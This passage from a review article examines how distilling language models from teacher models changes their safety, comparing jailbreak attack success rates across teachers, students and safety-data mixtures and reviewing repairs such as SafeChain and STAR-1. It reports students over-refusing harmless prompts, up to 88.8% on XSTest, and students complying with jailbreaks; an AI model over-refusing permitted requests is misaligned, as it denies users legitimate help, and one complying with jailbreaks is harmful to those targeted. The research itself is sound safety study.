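| X | Mathematics | 10% | 12% | 14% |
| X | Everyday requests | 12% | 16% | 22% |
| Y | Mathematics | 11% | 14% | 20% |
| Y | Everyday requests | 13% | 18% | 52% |

In the control column, each starting model trains on its own answers to the prompts, so it gets the same training as the other students but learns from no other model. For model Y on everyday requests, training itself therefore adds 3 points, learning from the cautious teacher adds another 5, and switching from the cautious teacher to the permissive one adds 34.

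The average rate is 27% with the permissive teacher and 15% with the cautious one, so the teacher's average effect is 12 percentage points. The same calculation gives 10 points for the starting model and 12 for the prompts.

The effect of one factor depends on the others, which these averages don't show. The permissive teacher adds 2, 6, 6 and 34 points in the four rows, so the average of 12 describes none of them well.

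An interaction between the teacher, starting model and prompts also makes it impossible to divide the blame among them. The least safe student's rate is 40 points worse than the safest's. Replacing only its teacher would lower the rate by 34 points, only its starting model by 30, and only its prompts by 32, which add up to 96 points. But giving the safest student only the worse teacher, starting model or prompts raises its rate by just 2, 2 or 4 points respectively. The teacher's share of the gap is therefore 34 points or 2, depending on which student we start with.

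### Keeping everything else equal

A controlled experiment would need to give all teachers the same questions, as Tang and Yen did with their opposed teachers. Even then, the training data can differ in other ways, such as in length. *Learning to Reason* (2025) collected 242,000 mathematics problems that both a version of DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had solved correctly. R1's responses averaged about 15,500 tokens and gpt-oss-120b's about 3,500. A student of R1 would train on about 3.8 billion tokens and a student of gpt-oss-120b on about 0.8 billion. A difference in their safety could come from the amount of text.

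The training method also has to stay the same. Mansurov and colleagues found that a planted refusal passed to students much more easily through probabilities than through text, and *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* reports that the format of the prompts affects how much safety a student loses. Cao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary instructions in two ways. The model complied with 34% to 59% of harmful requests when they trained a small set of added weights, and with 54% to 84% when they trained the whole model on the same datasets.

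Which starting models a study should use depends on what it tests. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) compares reasoning ability across many teachers and five students. It uses only pretrained starting models so that earlier instruction tuning doesn't overlap with the teachers' data. Pretrained models would also suit a test of whether safety transfers, but a test of whether safety is lost needs instruction-tuned ones.

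Each combination also needs several training runs, because results vary with the random seed. Cao and colleagues found that runs differing only in seed varied in harmful compliance by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, report that Llama-3.2-1B fulfilled 73% to 82% of unsafe requests after the same training, depending on the seed. The invented experiment has 12 conditions, so five runs of each would mean training 60 models.

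Finally, judges should not know which student wrote an answer. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026), five people labeled answers in random order without knowing which model wrote each one or how it was trained.

### Seven teachers and six students

Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, came close to this design by training every combination of seven teachers and six students on the same prompts. They used deliberative alignment, the training in applying safety rules that OpenAI also gave GPT-OSS-20B, so the data was meant to make the students safer. The method works as follows:

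1. The teacher receives a prompt together with the safety rules for its category, such as self-harm or privacy. It reasons about how the rules apply and then answers.
2. The researchers remove the rules from the prompt and filter the responses with a safety classifier.
3. The student trains on the prompt, the reasoning and the answer. It never sees the rules, so it has to learn to recall them.
4. Reinforcement learning can then improve the student further.

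In OpenAI's original version, a model learns from its own reasoning. Pathmanathan and Huang instead used DeepSeek's six R1 students as teachers, along with Alibaba's QwQ-32B. Their own students were small instruction-tuned models. The table shows attack success rates on 2,000 WildJailbreak prompts after SFT, before any reinforcement learning:

| Teacher | Qwen 0.5B | Qwen 1.5B | Llama 1B | Gemma 1B | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B |
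|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 48.1% | 51.1% | 18.7% | not reported | 24.8% | 35.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 14.4% | 26.4% | 20.0% | 18.2% | 20.0% | 22.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 16.4% | 21.9% | 21.4% | 24.3% | 22.4% | 17.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 11.6% | 26.5% | 11.0% | 41.0% | 25.0% | 9.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14.0% | 20.8% | 44.1% | 20.8% | 25.1% | 15.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 15.4% | 24.0% | 25.6% | 27.2% | 35.5% | 21.0% |
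| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 13.7% | 18.8% | 47.3% | 20.3% | 28.6% | 19.3% |
| QwQ-32B | 37.6% | 67.3% | 20.4% | 44.3% | 35.5% | 54.2% |

The larger teachers gave fewer harmful responses to the training prompts, but their students were not safer. The average rate of harmful responses across the six students was 20.2% with the 1.5B teacher and 24.7% with the 70B teacher. Pathmanathan and Huang contrast this with *EASE* (2025), an earlier study that linked the safety gap between teacher and student to their difference in size. But the smallest teacher made its students less capable. The Qwen 14B student solved 44.2% of GSM8K problems after learning from the 1.5B teacher and 87.1% after learning from the 32B one.

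A teacher's own starting model doesn't predict the result either. QwQ-32B and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B both began as Qwen2.5-32B, but their students' average rates were 43.2% and 24.8%.

Which teacher produces the safer student depends on the student model. The Llama student was much safer with the 8B teacher than with the 70B teacher (11.0% vs. 47.3%), but the order was reversed for the Gemma student (41.0% vs. 20.3%). The same reversal appears on the study's two other safety tests, StrongREJECT and a set of jailbreaks called DAN.

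An analysis of variance can roughly divide the differences among the 42 students by source. It attributes 39% of the variation to the teacher, 11% to the starting model, and the other 50% to interaction between the two and chance. Without QwQ-32B, the teacher's share falls to 5% and the starting model's rises to 34%, so which matters more depends on whether we include one unusual teacher. QwQ-32B's Qwen 0.5B and Qwen 1.5B students also solved only 4.1% and 5.7% of GSM8K problems, fewer than with any other teacher, so their training may have gone wrong more generally.

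Some of the interaction could be chance, because the study reports only one set of results for each combination. Using a random answer from each student instead of its first changed no rate in the table by more than 2.5 points, but retraining the students could change the rates more. The filter also removed more examples from teachers that gave more unsafe responses, so the training sets differed in more than which teacher wrote them.

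Later training can change the ranking again. Pathmanathan and Huang trained some students further with reinforcement learning that rewarded safe answers. Among three Llama students, the one taught by the 8B teacher went from the safest to the least safe, as its rate rose from 11.0% to 34.1%.

### Do unsafe answers come from the starting model?

Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight answers to each harmful prompt and found that students often gave safe answers to prompts on which they had also failed. To see what set the unsafe answers apart, they compared each student with its starting model in two ways. The first was the average KL divergence between the two models' predictions over the $L$ tokens of a prompt and its response:

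$$D = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{l=1}^{L} \text{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid t_{<l}) \,\|\, \pi_0(\cdot \mid t_{<l})\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the student, $\pi_0$ is its starting model, and $t_{<l}$ is the text before token $l$. The second was the cosine similarity of the two models' activations, $h$ and $h_0$, at the last token of the response:

$$s = \frac{h \cdot h_0}{\|h\| \, \|h_0\|}$$

The divergence was lower and the similarity higher for unsafe answers, which means the student was behaving more like its starting model when it gave them. Pathmanathan and Huang conclude that the unsafe behavior comes from that model.

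They used this to build a selection method. The student writes eight answers, and the method keeps the one with the lowest similarity $s$. The developer doesn't need a separate safety judge, but has to run the starting model as well as the student.

With activations from layer 12, the method lowered attack success rates by a relative average of 28.2% on DAN, 31.3% on WildJailbreak and 35.4% on StrongREJECT. For example, the WildJailbreak rate for the Qwen 14B student of the 14B teacher fell from 15.4% to 5.7%. Choosing answers at random made almost no difference. After reinforcement learning, the average reductions were 21.9%, 35.3% and 48.0%.

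The method also lowered accuracy by a relative 7.6% on GSM8K and 11.4% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. It made some students less safe. For example, the WildJailbreak rate rose from 25.0% to 34.7% for the Qwen 7B student of the 8B teacher. The study's larger reductions, such as 47.5% on WildJailbreak, rely on choosing the best layer for each model and test, which a developer would not know in advance.

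The method's success shows that similarity to the starting model helps identify unsafe answers, but it is weak evidence about where those answers come from. The students had learned to reason about safety rules before refusing, which their starting models had not. A refusal that includes this reasoning will therefore look unlike the starting model's output, and an ordinary compliant answer will look more like it, regardless of why the student complied.

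The starting models' attack success rates also did not predict how safe the students would be. Llama 1B was the safest before distillation, at 18.7%, but its average rate afterward was 27.1%. Qwen 0.5B fell from 48.1% to an average of 17.6%. A more direct test would use the same data to train two versions of one starting model, one with prior safety training and one without.

### Changing one factor at a time

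Fraser and colleagues ran the own-answers control described above by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-1B on harmless questions from Dolly and Alpaca, once with the datasets' original answers and once with answers the model had written itself. The model lost far less safety when trained on its own answers, and on Dolly it became slightly safer after the first pass through the data. Most of the damage therefore came from the content or style of the datasets' answers, not from the training process. Those answers did not come from a chosen teacher, so the experiment can't show whether a different teacher would have done less damage.

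*Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* varied the teacher, the answers and the starting model in separate experiments. Its training data consists of 1,000 jailbreak prompts, for which a teacher explains how each prompt disguises a harmful request and then refuses. These are the results for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on HarmBench:

| Teacher | What the student trained on | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
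| None | – | 79.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Explanation and refusal | 14.3% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking | Explanation and refusal | 51.3% |
| The student itself | Explanation and refusal | 76.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Refusal only | 80.0% |

The choice of teacher made a large difference, but so did the content of the answers. DeepSeek-V3.2's refusals did not help at all on this test without the explanations. A better teacher may therefore produce a safer student mainly because it writes better explanations. If so, the teacher and the data are not separate causes.

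The starting model mattered too. In the study, eight models trained on DeepSeek-V3.2's full data ended with rates from 9.0% to 44.8%. Four of them had started between 76% and 81% but ended at 14.3%, 25.0%, 34.8% and 42.0%. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B improved the most, but it had an advantage because the researchers had built the training prompts by finding jailbreaks that worked on it. Students also responded differently to o1-mini's refusals in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*.

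These experiments change one factor while holding the others at a single setting, so they can't detect interactions between factors. For example, the student's own explanations helped little here, but Lee and colleagues made several models safer with safe reasoning that the models had written themselves.

### Harmless answers from different teachers

A teacher that answers only harmless prompts can also affect a student's weaknesses. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, compared 20 open models and found that when two models represent harmless prompts similarly, jailbreaks that work well on one tend to work on the other.

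They then tested whether distillation makes models more alike. They trained three students on teachers' answers to 52,000 harmless Alpaca instructions, with each teacher from a different model family than its student. To keep the students from losing their refusals, they added refusals that the students had written. To measure how similar two models were, they took each of 10,000 prompts, found the 100 prompts closest to it in each model's representations, and calculated how much the two sets overlapped. For a Qwen student of Gemma-2-27B, the overlap rose from 0.28 to 0.42.

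In all three pairs, jailbreaks that worked well on the student also became more likely to work on its teacher. Angell and colleagues conclude that the students inherited their teachers' weaknesses. This supports blaming the teacher for which jailbreaks work on a student, but it doesn't show that the student became less safe overall. Another possible explanation is that training left the students vulnerable mainly to jailbreaks that work on most models. A comparison with students of a different teacher would show whether the shared weaknesses are specific to each pair.

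A teacher's own bias score is a poor guide to how training on its harmless answers will change a particular student. *LLM See, LLM Do* (2024) trained several students on different teachers' answers to neutral prompts and measured the students' social bias. Llama 2 7B's disability bias score rose from 7.71% to 13.88% after it was trained on answers from Llama 2 13B. But some students became less biased even though their teachers were more biased than they were.

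### When is there a single culprit?

Blaming one factor is reasonable if its effect stays much the same when the other factors change. Cao and colleagues found that training on Alpaca weakened refusal in all seven chat models in their main experiment, with all three random seeds, so it is fair to blame the data there. Tang and Yen found that students of the Qwen3 teachers ranked in the same order as those teachers in all three model families, which suggests that the teacher is responsible.

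Training on school mathematics, by contrast, clearly weakened refusal only in OLMo-2-13B, again with all three seeds. The damage came from the combination of this data and this model, so neither alone is to blame.

A developer can still ask how changing a single factor would affect a particular student. In Pathmanathan and Huang's experiment, replacing the 70B teacher with the 8B one would make the Llama student much safer but double the Gemma student's attack success rate.

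## Does adding safety examples to the distillation data work?

Even with little choice of teacher or starting model, a developer can add safety data to the training set, meaning harmful and borderline requests, each with a good response from the teacher. Yong and Bach needed only 50 such examples among 1,000 reasoning problems to make a student refuse more than 95% of harmful requests. Yet in another study, training on about 28,000 answers from a very safe teacher made students less safe. The design of the data explains at least part of the difference.

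### How developers build a safety mixture

Developers first need to collect plainly harmful requests, jailbreaks that disguise a harmful request, and harmless requests that look harmful. Public datasets supply all three. WildJailbreak, described in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026), pairs harmful requests and jailbreaks with harmless prompts that resemble them. *WildGuard* (2024) presents a similar training set of 86,759 items, with examples of both refusals and compliance.

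Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones stop the student from learning a crude rule. Suppose every training prompt with the word "kill" comes with a refusal. A student that refuses whenever it sees the word fits this data perfectly, but it will also refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program. Adding that question with a helpful answer raises the loss of a student that follows this rule.

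Next, the teacher answers the prompts, with or without a reasoning trace. Some developers show the teacher written safety rules and then delete them from the training prompt, as in deliberative alignment. *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes doing this for a 14-billion-parameter Microsoft model distilled from OpenAI's o3-mini. According to *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), the Korean company SK Telecom used more specific rules for its 688-billion-parameter model A.X K2, sorting prompts into 50 combinations of subject area and task, each with its own rules.

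The last step is to filter the answers, usually with another model as the judge. SK Telecom removed answers that contained unsafe content or refused too much, and preferred those that still helped with any harmless part of a request.

Filtering can leave gaps in the safety data because some harmful prompts never produce an acceptable refusal. Suppose a teacher refuses 95 of 100 plain harmful requests but only 60 of 100 jailbreaks. After filtering, jailbreaks make up 39% of the examples, down from half, and the missing ones are those the teacher handles worst. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) proposes retrying a failed prompt while steering the model more and more strongly toward refusal, or attaching a neutral refusal written for another prompt.

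### How small is the share?

If a dataset has $N$ other examples and safety data should make up a share $s$ of the total, the developer needs

$$n = \frac{sN}{1-s}$$

safety examples. DeepSeek listed no safety category among the 804,745 examples for its R1 students. To make up 5% of the enlarged dataset, it would have had to add 0.05 × 804,745 / 0.95, or about 42,000.

Five percent is a common reference point for the share of safety examples in the training data. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Bianchi and colleagues that about 5% refusals is often enough to get safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts. Yong and Bach's 50 examples made up 4.8% of their mixture.

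Some released models have a smaller share than this. The table adds two reasoning models from the Allen Institute for AI, whose training data *Olmo 3* (2025) lists source by source:

| Model | Safety examples | All SFT examples | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 89,642 | 2,268,468 | 4.0% |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | 86,224 | 2,253,916 | 3.8% |
| A.X K2, examples with reasoning | 34,083 | 6,685,246 | 0.5% |
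| A.X K2, examples without reasoning | 48,777 | 2,364,418 | 2.1% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Not given | Over 1.4 million | Unknown |

Safety data can make up a far smaller share of the tokens than of the examples, because refusals are short and reasoning traces are long. If 50 refusals of 60 tokens each are mixed with 950 mathematics solutions of 6,000 tokens each, safety data makes up 5% of the examples but only 0.05% of the tokens. In A.X K2's data, examples with reasoning outnumber those without by less than three to one but contain about 13 times as many tokens.

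Developers can also raise the share of safety examples by repeating existing ones during training. Abdin and colleagues gave each data source a weight that set how many times the model trained on it.

### Results from released models

The technical reports for these models describe their safety data in much more detail than its effect. Phi-4-reasoning started from the instruction-tuned Phi-4, which had already had safety training on preference data (*Phi-4 Technical Report*, 2024). In simulated conversations that tested for jailbreaks and harmful content, Abdin and colleagues report a "minor regression" in safety from Phi-4 but give no figures. The safety data in Phi-4-reasoning's training mixture therefore didn't prevent all of the loss, but we can't tell how much it prevented without a student trained on the same mixture minus that data.

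They also tried starting from the version of Phi-4 that had not yet had this safety training. The resulting model's reasoning was about as good, but it was slightly less safe, which suggests that some of the earlier safety training survived distillation.

The Allen Institute trained one model on 100,000 reasoning examples and another on the same examples plus up to 100,000 safety examples. It published only the capability results, which don't show whether the safety data made the model safer. The added data had little overall effect on capability. The average over nine capability tests rose from 39.2 to 40.9, but nearly all of the gain came from a test of chat quality. The average of the other eight was almost unchanged, at 41.7 without the safety data and 41.9 with it. One coding score fell from 35.4 to 31.7.

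R1 wrote the safety answers for Olmo 3 Think, which may have limited their value. WildJailbreak supplied almost half of the safety prompts for the 7B model, and R1 gave unsafe responses to 37.2% of the WildJailbreak prompts in Jiang and colleagues' test. *Olmo 3* lists no filter that checks whether an answer is safe, only filters for other problems, such as incomplete or repetitive traces and mentions of other developers. Some of the safety examples may therefore show the student how to comply with harmful requests.

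After SFT, Olmo 3 Think 32B scored 64.8 on the Allen Institute's safety tests, where higher is safer. DeepSeek's 32B student, trained without a safety category, scored 63.6. The gap was wider at 7B, where Olmo scored 65.8 and DeepSeek's student scored 54.0. OpenThinker3-7B, trained on a math, code and science dataset that Olmo also used, scored 31.6. These results are inconsistent, and the starting models and the rest of the training data also differed.

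The effect of the safety examples is even harder to judge from a finished model's safety score, because later training can also change that score. Further reinforcement learning raised the safety score of Olmo 3 Think 32B from 68.8 to 83.6, although the prompts covered mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat and had no separate safety category.

SK Telecom tested A.X K2 on 224 Korean prompts designed to elicit harmful responses, most of them in conversations with several turns. Attacks succeeded 12.1% of the time with reasoning off and 33.9% with reasoning on, the mode with the smaller share of safety data. But the effect of reasoning varied among other models. It made almost no difference for Qwen3.5 and lowered the success rate for GLM-5.1 from 66.1% to 40.6%.

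Training on safety data also didn't guarantee a safe model. A.X K2's predecessor, A.X K1, trained on an earlier version of the same safety data, yet attacks on it succeeded 59.4% of the time with reasoning off and 65.2% with reasoning on. The newer version of the data may be better, but A.X K2 is also a larger model with different training.

### More refusals, more over-refusal

Experiments that vary only the mixture give better evidence about the effect of the share of safety data. In *Safety Mid-Training*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned pretrained models on mixtures with less and less safety data. The models became less safe as the share fell.

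The share of safety data mattered much less for models that had already had safety training between pretraining and SFT. In that stage, each model trained on its own notes and reasoning traces for both harmful and ordinary prompts. The notes covered the user's goal, the relevant facts and the possible consequences of answering. A judge model kept only material that passed its checks and scored at least 4 out of 5. This stage alone cut the average attack success rate of the pretrained Qwen3-8B from 25.4% to 4.9%, and the models remained largely safe even after SFT without safety data. The amount of safety data needed in a distillation mixture therefore depends on the starting model.

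Too many refusals can make a student decline harmless requests. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) fine-tuned five models on mixtures of harmless examples and refusals. This is the mixture it selected for each model:

| Model | Refusals in the mixture | Harmful prompts refused, before and after | Harmless prompts refused, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM | 5% | 86.2% → 92.3% | 19.4% → 16.5% |
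| Fanar-1-9B | 20% | 74.7% → 90.0% | 28.8% → 14.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5% | 79.6% → 92.8% | 10.6% → 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5% | 71.1% → 92.8% | 9.5% → 22.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5% | 69.9% → 92.4% | 8.3% → 18.6% |

Making safety examples 5% of the distillation data was enough to raise refusal of harmful prompts above 90% in four models, but it roughly doubled refusal of harmless prompts in three of them. The two models that initially refused the most harmless prompts refused fewer after training, probably because the data also contained many examples of answering harmless requests.

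Raising the share of refusals further, from 20% to 30%, brought little benefit. ALLaM refused 94.7% of harmful prompts at both levels, but the share of harmless prompts it refused rose from 25.8% to 28.1%.

The same problem can appear when a developer adds only refusals. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes a small Brazilian Portuguese model whose developers expanded the refusals in a separate safety stage but kept the number of general examples fixed. The share of general examples fell from about 49% to 10.6%, and over-refusal nearly doubled. They measured over-refusal on only 34 prompts, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

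### A safety dataset that made students less safe

*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* is the clearest case in which safety data made models less safe. The researchers sent 28,190 harmful or sensitive prompts in ten languages to o1-mini and trained three instruction-tuned students on its answers. They tested the students on 3,150 prompts from a different dataset, MultiJail, which also has ten languages but shares only four with the training data. GPT-4o judged the responses.

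The jailbreak success rate rose by 16.6 points for Gemma-2-2B and by 2.6 points for Qwen3-8B, and both increases held up across five training runs. The 1.4-point rise for Llama-3-8B could easily be due to chance. Larger students did no better as a group. The rate rose from 3.2% to 11.6% for Llama-2-13B and from 4.8% to 11.6% for Gemma-3-12B, but only from 6.9% to 7.7% for Qwen3-14B.

The researchers suggest three causes that could work together:

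- **Borderline refusals.** Many of o1-mini's safe answers discuss the sensitive subject at length, which may blur the student's sense of what to refuse.
- **Amplified weaknesses.** The student may exaggerate flaws in a teacher that is itself jailbroken 3.1% of the time.
- **Forgetting.** Narrow training may erase some of the student's earlier safety training.

They tested only the first of these. Asked whether Hitler had some good ideas, for example, o1-mini mentioned motorways and employment but concluded that they could not be separated from his crimes. The Gemma student copied the balanced tone but listed anti-Semitism among the ideas that had appealed to Germans at the time. A judge model classified 57.2% of o1-mini's answers as simple refusals, 33.1% as borderline and 9.7% as neither. The researchers then retrained the students on the simple refusals alone:

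| Student | Measure | Before | All answers | Simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Jailbreak success | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| | GSM8K accuracy | 70.4% | 62.6% | 61.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Jailbreak success | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| | GSM8K accuracy | 60.6% | 53.0% | 55.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | Jailbreak success | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |
| | GSM8K accuracy | 92.1% | 87.5% | 87.7% |

When trained on simple refusals only, Llama and Qwen became safer than they had been before distillation, and Gemma lost less than half as much safety as it had with the full dataset. This shows that the choice of answers mattered, but the borderline answers may not be the only cause. The researchers also removed the "neither" group, which includes answers in which o1-mini complied with a harmful request. They had not filtered the teacher's answers before the first round of training, so if o1-mini complied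 with 3.1% of the training prompts, as it did on MultiJail, the students learned from almost 900 unsafe answers. The reduced dataset was also 43% smaller, so a fair test would compare it with a random selection of the same size.

Llama's lower jailbreak success rate may also overstate its improvement. In earlier runs, this rate tended to be lower when more of Llama's answers were invalid, such as irrelevant or garbled text, and the results for simple refusals don't include the share of invalid answers.

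The other two explanations have less support. To test whether students amplify a teacher's weaknesses, the researchers would have needed a second teacher with a different failure rate. They cite the drop in mathematics scores as evidence of forgetting, but those scores stayed low when Llama and Qwen became safer. The losses in safety and mathematics therefore probably don't have exactly the same cause.

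The students also trained only on these prompts and answers, so the experiment is weak evidence about what happens when safety examples make up a few percent of a broad mixture. The data included no ordinary tasks, which could have helped preserve the students' mathematical ability. The study didn't measure over-refusal, which training only on refusals could easily have increased.

### Copying the refusal or the reasoning behind it

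o1-mini reasons before it answers, but the students saw only its answers. Simple refusals still made two of them safer. In *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment*, by contrast, refusals helped R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on HarmBench only when the teacher also explained how each prompt disguised its harmful request.

One likely reason for the difference is that refusal is determined at different points in the models' output. Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B write no reasoning trace, so training on short refusals directly changes the first words of their responses. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B writes a trace first, and short refusals don't include the reasoning that leads from the request to the refusal. The two studies also used different prompts and teachers, so comparing them can't confirm this explanation.

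Copied reasoning may still be superficial. Phi-4-reasoning tends to repeat versions of its teacher's safety guidelines in its traces, even though the developers removed those guidelines from its training prompts. This repetition doesn't prove that the guidelines affect its answers. Yamaguchi and colleagues raise the same concern about distilled reasoning in general.

Training on another model's reasoning can also weaken the student's own. Lee and colleagues trained finished reasoning models on safety data from a different model family. Safety sometimes improved, by 25.3% for one R1 student that learned from Qwen3-8B, but reasoning performance fell noticeably in every pairing. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) attributes such losses to the gap between the dataset's style and the student's. Its method has the student rewrite the dataset's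 reasoning traces and answers in its own style before training on them.

### Which choices matter?

The best-supported advice is to include some safety data and balance it with harmless requests. In several experiments, a share of around 5% was enough, but that threshold is not universal. Adding more refusals soon makes the student decline harmless requests without making it much safer. Training on a safe teacher's unfiltered answers can also do harm, so developers should check each answer, including those that discuss a sensitive subject without giving harmful help.

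Including the reasoning behind a refusal seems worthwhile for students that reason, though the evidence comes from few models. How much safety examples reduce capability appears to depend on what else is in the data. Yong and Bach's mixed data did not lower their student's reasoning scores, and the Allen Institute's mixture lowered some scores but not the average. Training on o1-mini's safety answers alone lowered students' GSM8K scores by 5 to 8 points.

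## Can safety be restored after distillation?

A developer who downloads a student model can't change the data it was distilled on, but can still retrain it, merge it with another model or run it differently. Zhou and colleagues tested the 70B R1 student and concluded that reasoning models need additional safety training after distillation.

Safety can be restored only if the student had safety training before distillation. Of DeepSeek's six distilled models, only the 70B did, and researchers have tested most repairs on the smaller ones. The results therefore mainly show how much safety a repair can add, rather than whether it recovers what distillation removed.

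### Turning off the reasoning trace

The simplest repair, which needs no training, is to place an empty reasoning trace at the start of each reply, which forces the student to answer immediately. When Jiang and colleagues did this, unsafe responses on StrongREJECT fell from 63.6% to 0.3% for the 7B student and from 44.7% to 0.3% for the 70B student. On WildJailbreak, the rates fell from 50.4% to 10.8% and from 32.8% to 1.2%, respectively.

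The student also loses the reasoning it was distilled to learn. A developer could turn off reasoning only for suspicious prompts, but would need a reliable way to detect them. Both tests contain only harmful prompts, so they can't show whether the students also refused harmless prompts more often.

### Training on safe reasoning traces

Most methods for restoring safety fine-tune the student on examples in which a model reasons about a request before answering it safely. To build the SafeChain dataset, Jiang and colleagues had the 70B student answer 50,000 harmful and harmless prompts five times each. They kept a prompt only if a safety classifier labeled all five responses safe, then picked one of the five at random. This left 40,000 examples, 55% of them with harmless prompts.

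Training the 7B student on SafeChain lowered its unsafe rate from 63.6% to 46.6% on StrongREJECT and from 50.4% to 38.8% on WildJailbreak. Its math and coding scores mostly held steady or rose. Safety may have improved so little because SafeChain kept a prompt only if all five of the 70B student's responses to it were safe. A prompt that the 70B student answers safely 90% of the time has a 59% chance of passing this filter, and one it answers safely 50% of the time has a 3% chance. The dataset therefore contains few of the prompts that the 70B student often answered unsafely.

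For comparison, Jiang and colleagues trained the 7B student on GPT-3.5's safe answers to the same prompts. These answers contain no reasoning traces. Unsafe responses fell below 5% on both tests, but the student's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, dropped from 39.3% to 14.5%.

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *STAR-1*, used far fewer examples and chose them more strictly. They gave R1 about 41,000 harmful requests, each with a written policy for its category, such as self-harm or privacy. GPT-4o then scored the responses for safety, use of the relevant rules and sound reasoning. Only 2,368 got full marks on all three, and the researchers reduced these to 1,000 while keeping a balance of topics and sources. They compared the result with SafeChain on two R1 students, averaging four safety tests and five reasoning tests:

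| Repair data | 1.5B student, unsafe | 1.5B student, reasoning | 7B student, unsafe | 7B student, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.2% | 44.2% | 54.6% | 60.4% |
| SafeChain, 1,000 examples | 33.9% | 41.3% | 32.9% | 60.6% |
| SafeChain, 40,000 examples | 28.7% | 40.0% | 29.4% | 59.7% |
| STAR-1, 1,000 examples | 9.7% | 43.0% | 6.7% | 57.4% |

The reasoning traces in the STAR-1 examples made the 7B student safer. When Wang and colleagues trained it on the answers alone, its unsafe rate was 20.8%, compared with 6.7% when they included the traces. For ordinary instruction-tuned models, which don't write traces, training on the answers alone worked better.

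STAR-1 contains only harmful requests, and students trained on it became overcautious. Two of them refused an average of 31% of harmless XSTest prompts. Adding 915 harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones lowered this to 22%, but raised the average unsafe rate from 6.0% to 9.7%.

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) produced a more extreme case in *RealSafe-R1*. They instructed R1 to refuse obviously risky requests, gave it only harmful prompts and kept 15,000 explicit refusals. After training on these, R1 students of five sizes complied with almost none of the plain harmful requests in StrongREJECT. But the 7B student refused 88.8% of XSTest's harmless prompts, up from 8.4%, and 98.0% of its harmful ones, so it barely distinguished between them. The 32B student refused only 18.8% of the harmless prompts, up from 4.8%.

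### The safety tax

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, gave this name to the reasoning ability that a model loses through safety training. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it using the change in reasoning performance $J$ between the model before the repair, $\theta_0$, and after it, $\theta$:

$$\Delta = J(\theta) - J(\theta_0)$$

If $\Delta$ is negative, its size is the tax.

Huang and colleagues measured how much reasoning ability a model loses through safety training. They used s1.1-32B, a reasoning model made from an instruction-tuned Qwen model, so their results can also show whether lost safety can be restored. They tested two safety training datasets of 1,000 examples each. One used harmful prompts from SafeChain, and the other, DirectRefusal, paired harmful prompts with a short, fixed reasoning trace and an immediate refusal.

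| Model | Harmful answers | Average reasoning score |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.8% |
| After reasoning training | 60.4% | 63.4% |
| Repaired with SafeChain | 30.8% | 56.3% |
| Repaired with DirectRefusal | 0.8% | 32.5% |

SafeChain recovered about two thirds of the model's lost safety but lowered its reasoning score by 7.1 points. DirectRefusal made the model safer than it had ever been, but worse at reasoning than it was before its reasoning training.

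Wang and colleagues found a much smaller loss of reasoning ability than Huang and colleagues did. Across five R1 students, training on STAR-1 changed average reasoning scores by between −3.0 and +1.3 points. The training settings may explain part of the difference, because Huang and colleagues used a learning rate five times as high. They also left out SafeChain's harmless examples, which could have helped preserve the model's reasoning.

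An average score can also hide a loss of general performance. Zhang and colleagues report that general performance held up in their repaired students, but their average includes TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness on which all five students improved. All five got worse at coding, and when TruthfulQA is excluded, the average drops by between 0.8 and 2.0 points for four of them.

Researchers have tried to reduce the safety tax by changing the training method as well as the data. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* describes one method that freezes the weights most important for reasoning while the model learns to refuse.

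### Letting the student write its own data

ThinkSafe, the method developed by Lee and colleagues, avoids an outside teacher altogether. It works as follows:

1. A frozen copy of the student receives each harmful prompt with an added instruction: "The following prompt is harmful. You should refuse to answer the prompt." It writes a reasoning trace and an answer.
2. The same copy answers harmless prompts without the instruction.
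3. A safety classifier removes unsafe responses.
4. The student trains on the remaining responses, paired with the original prompts without the added instruction.

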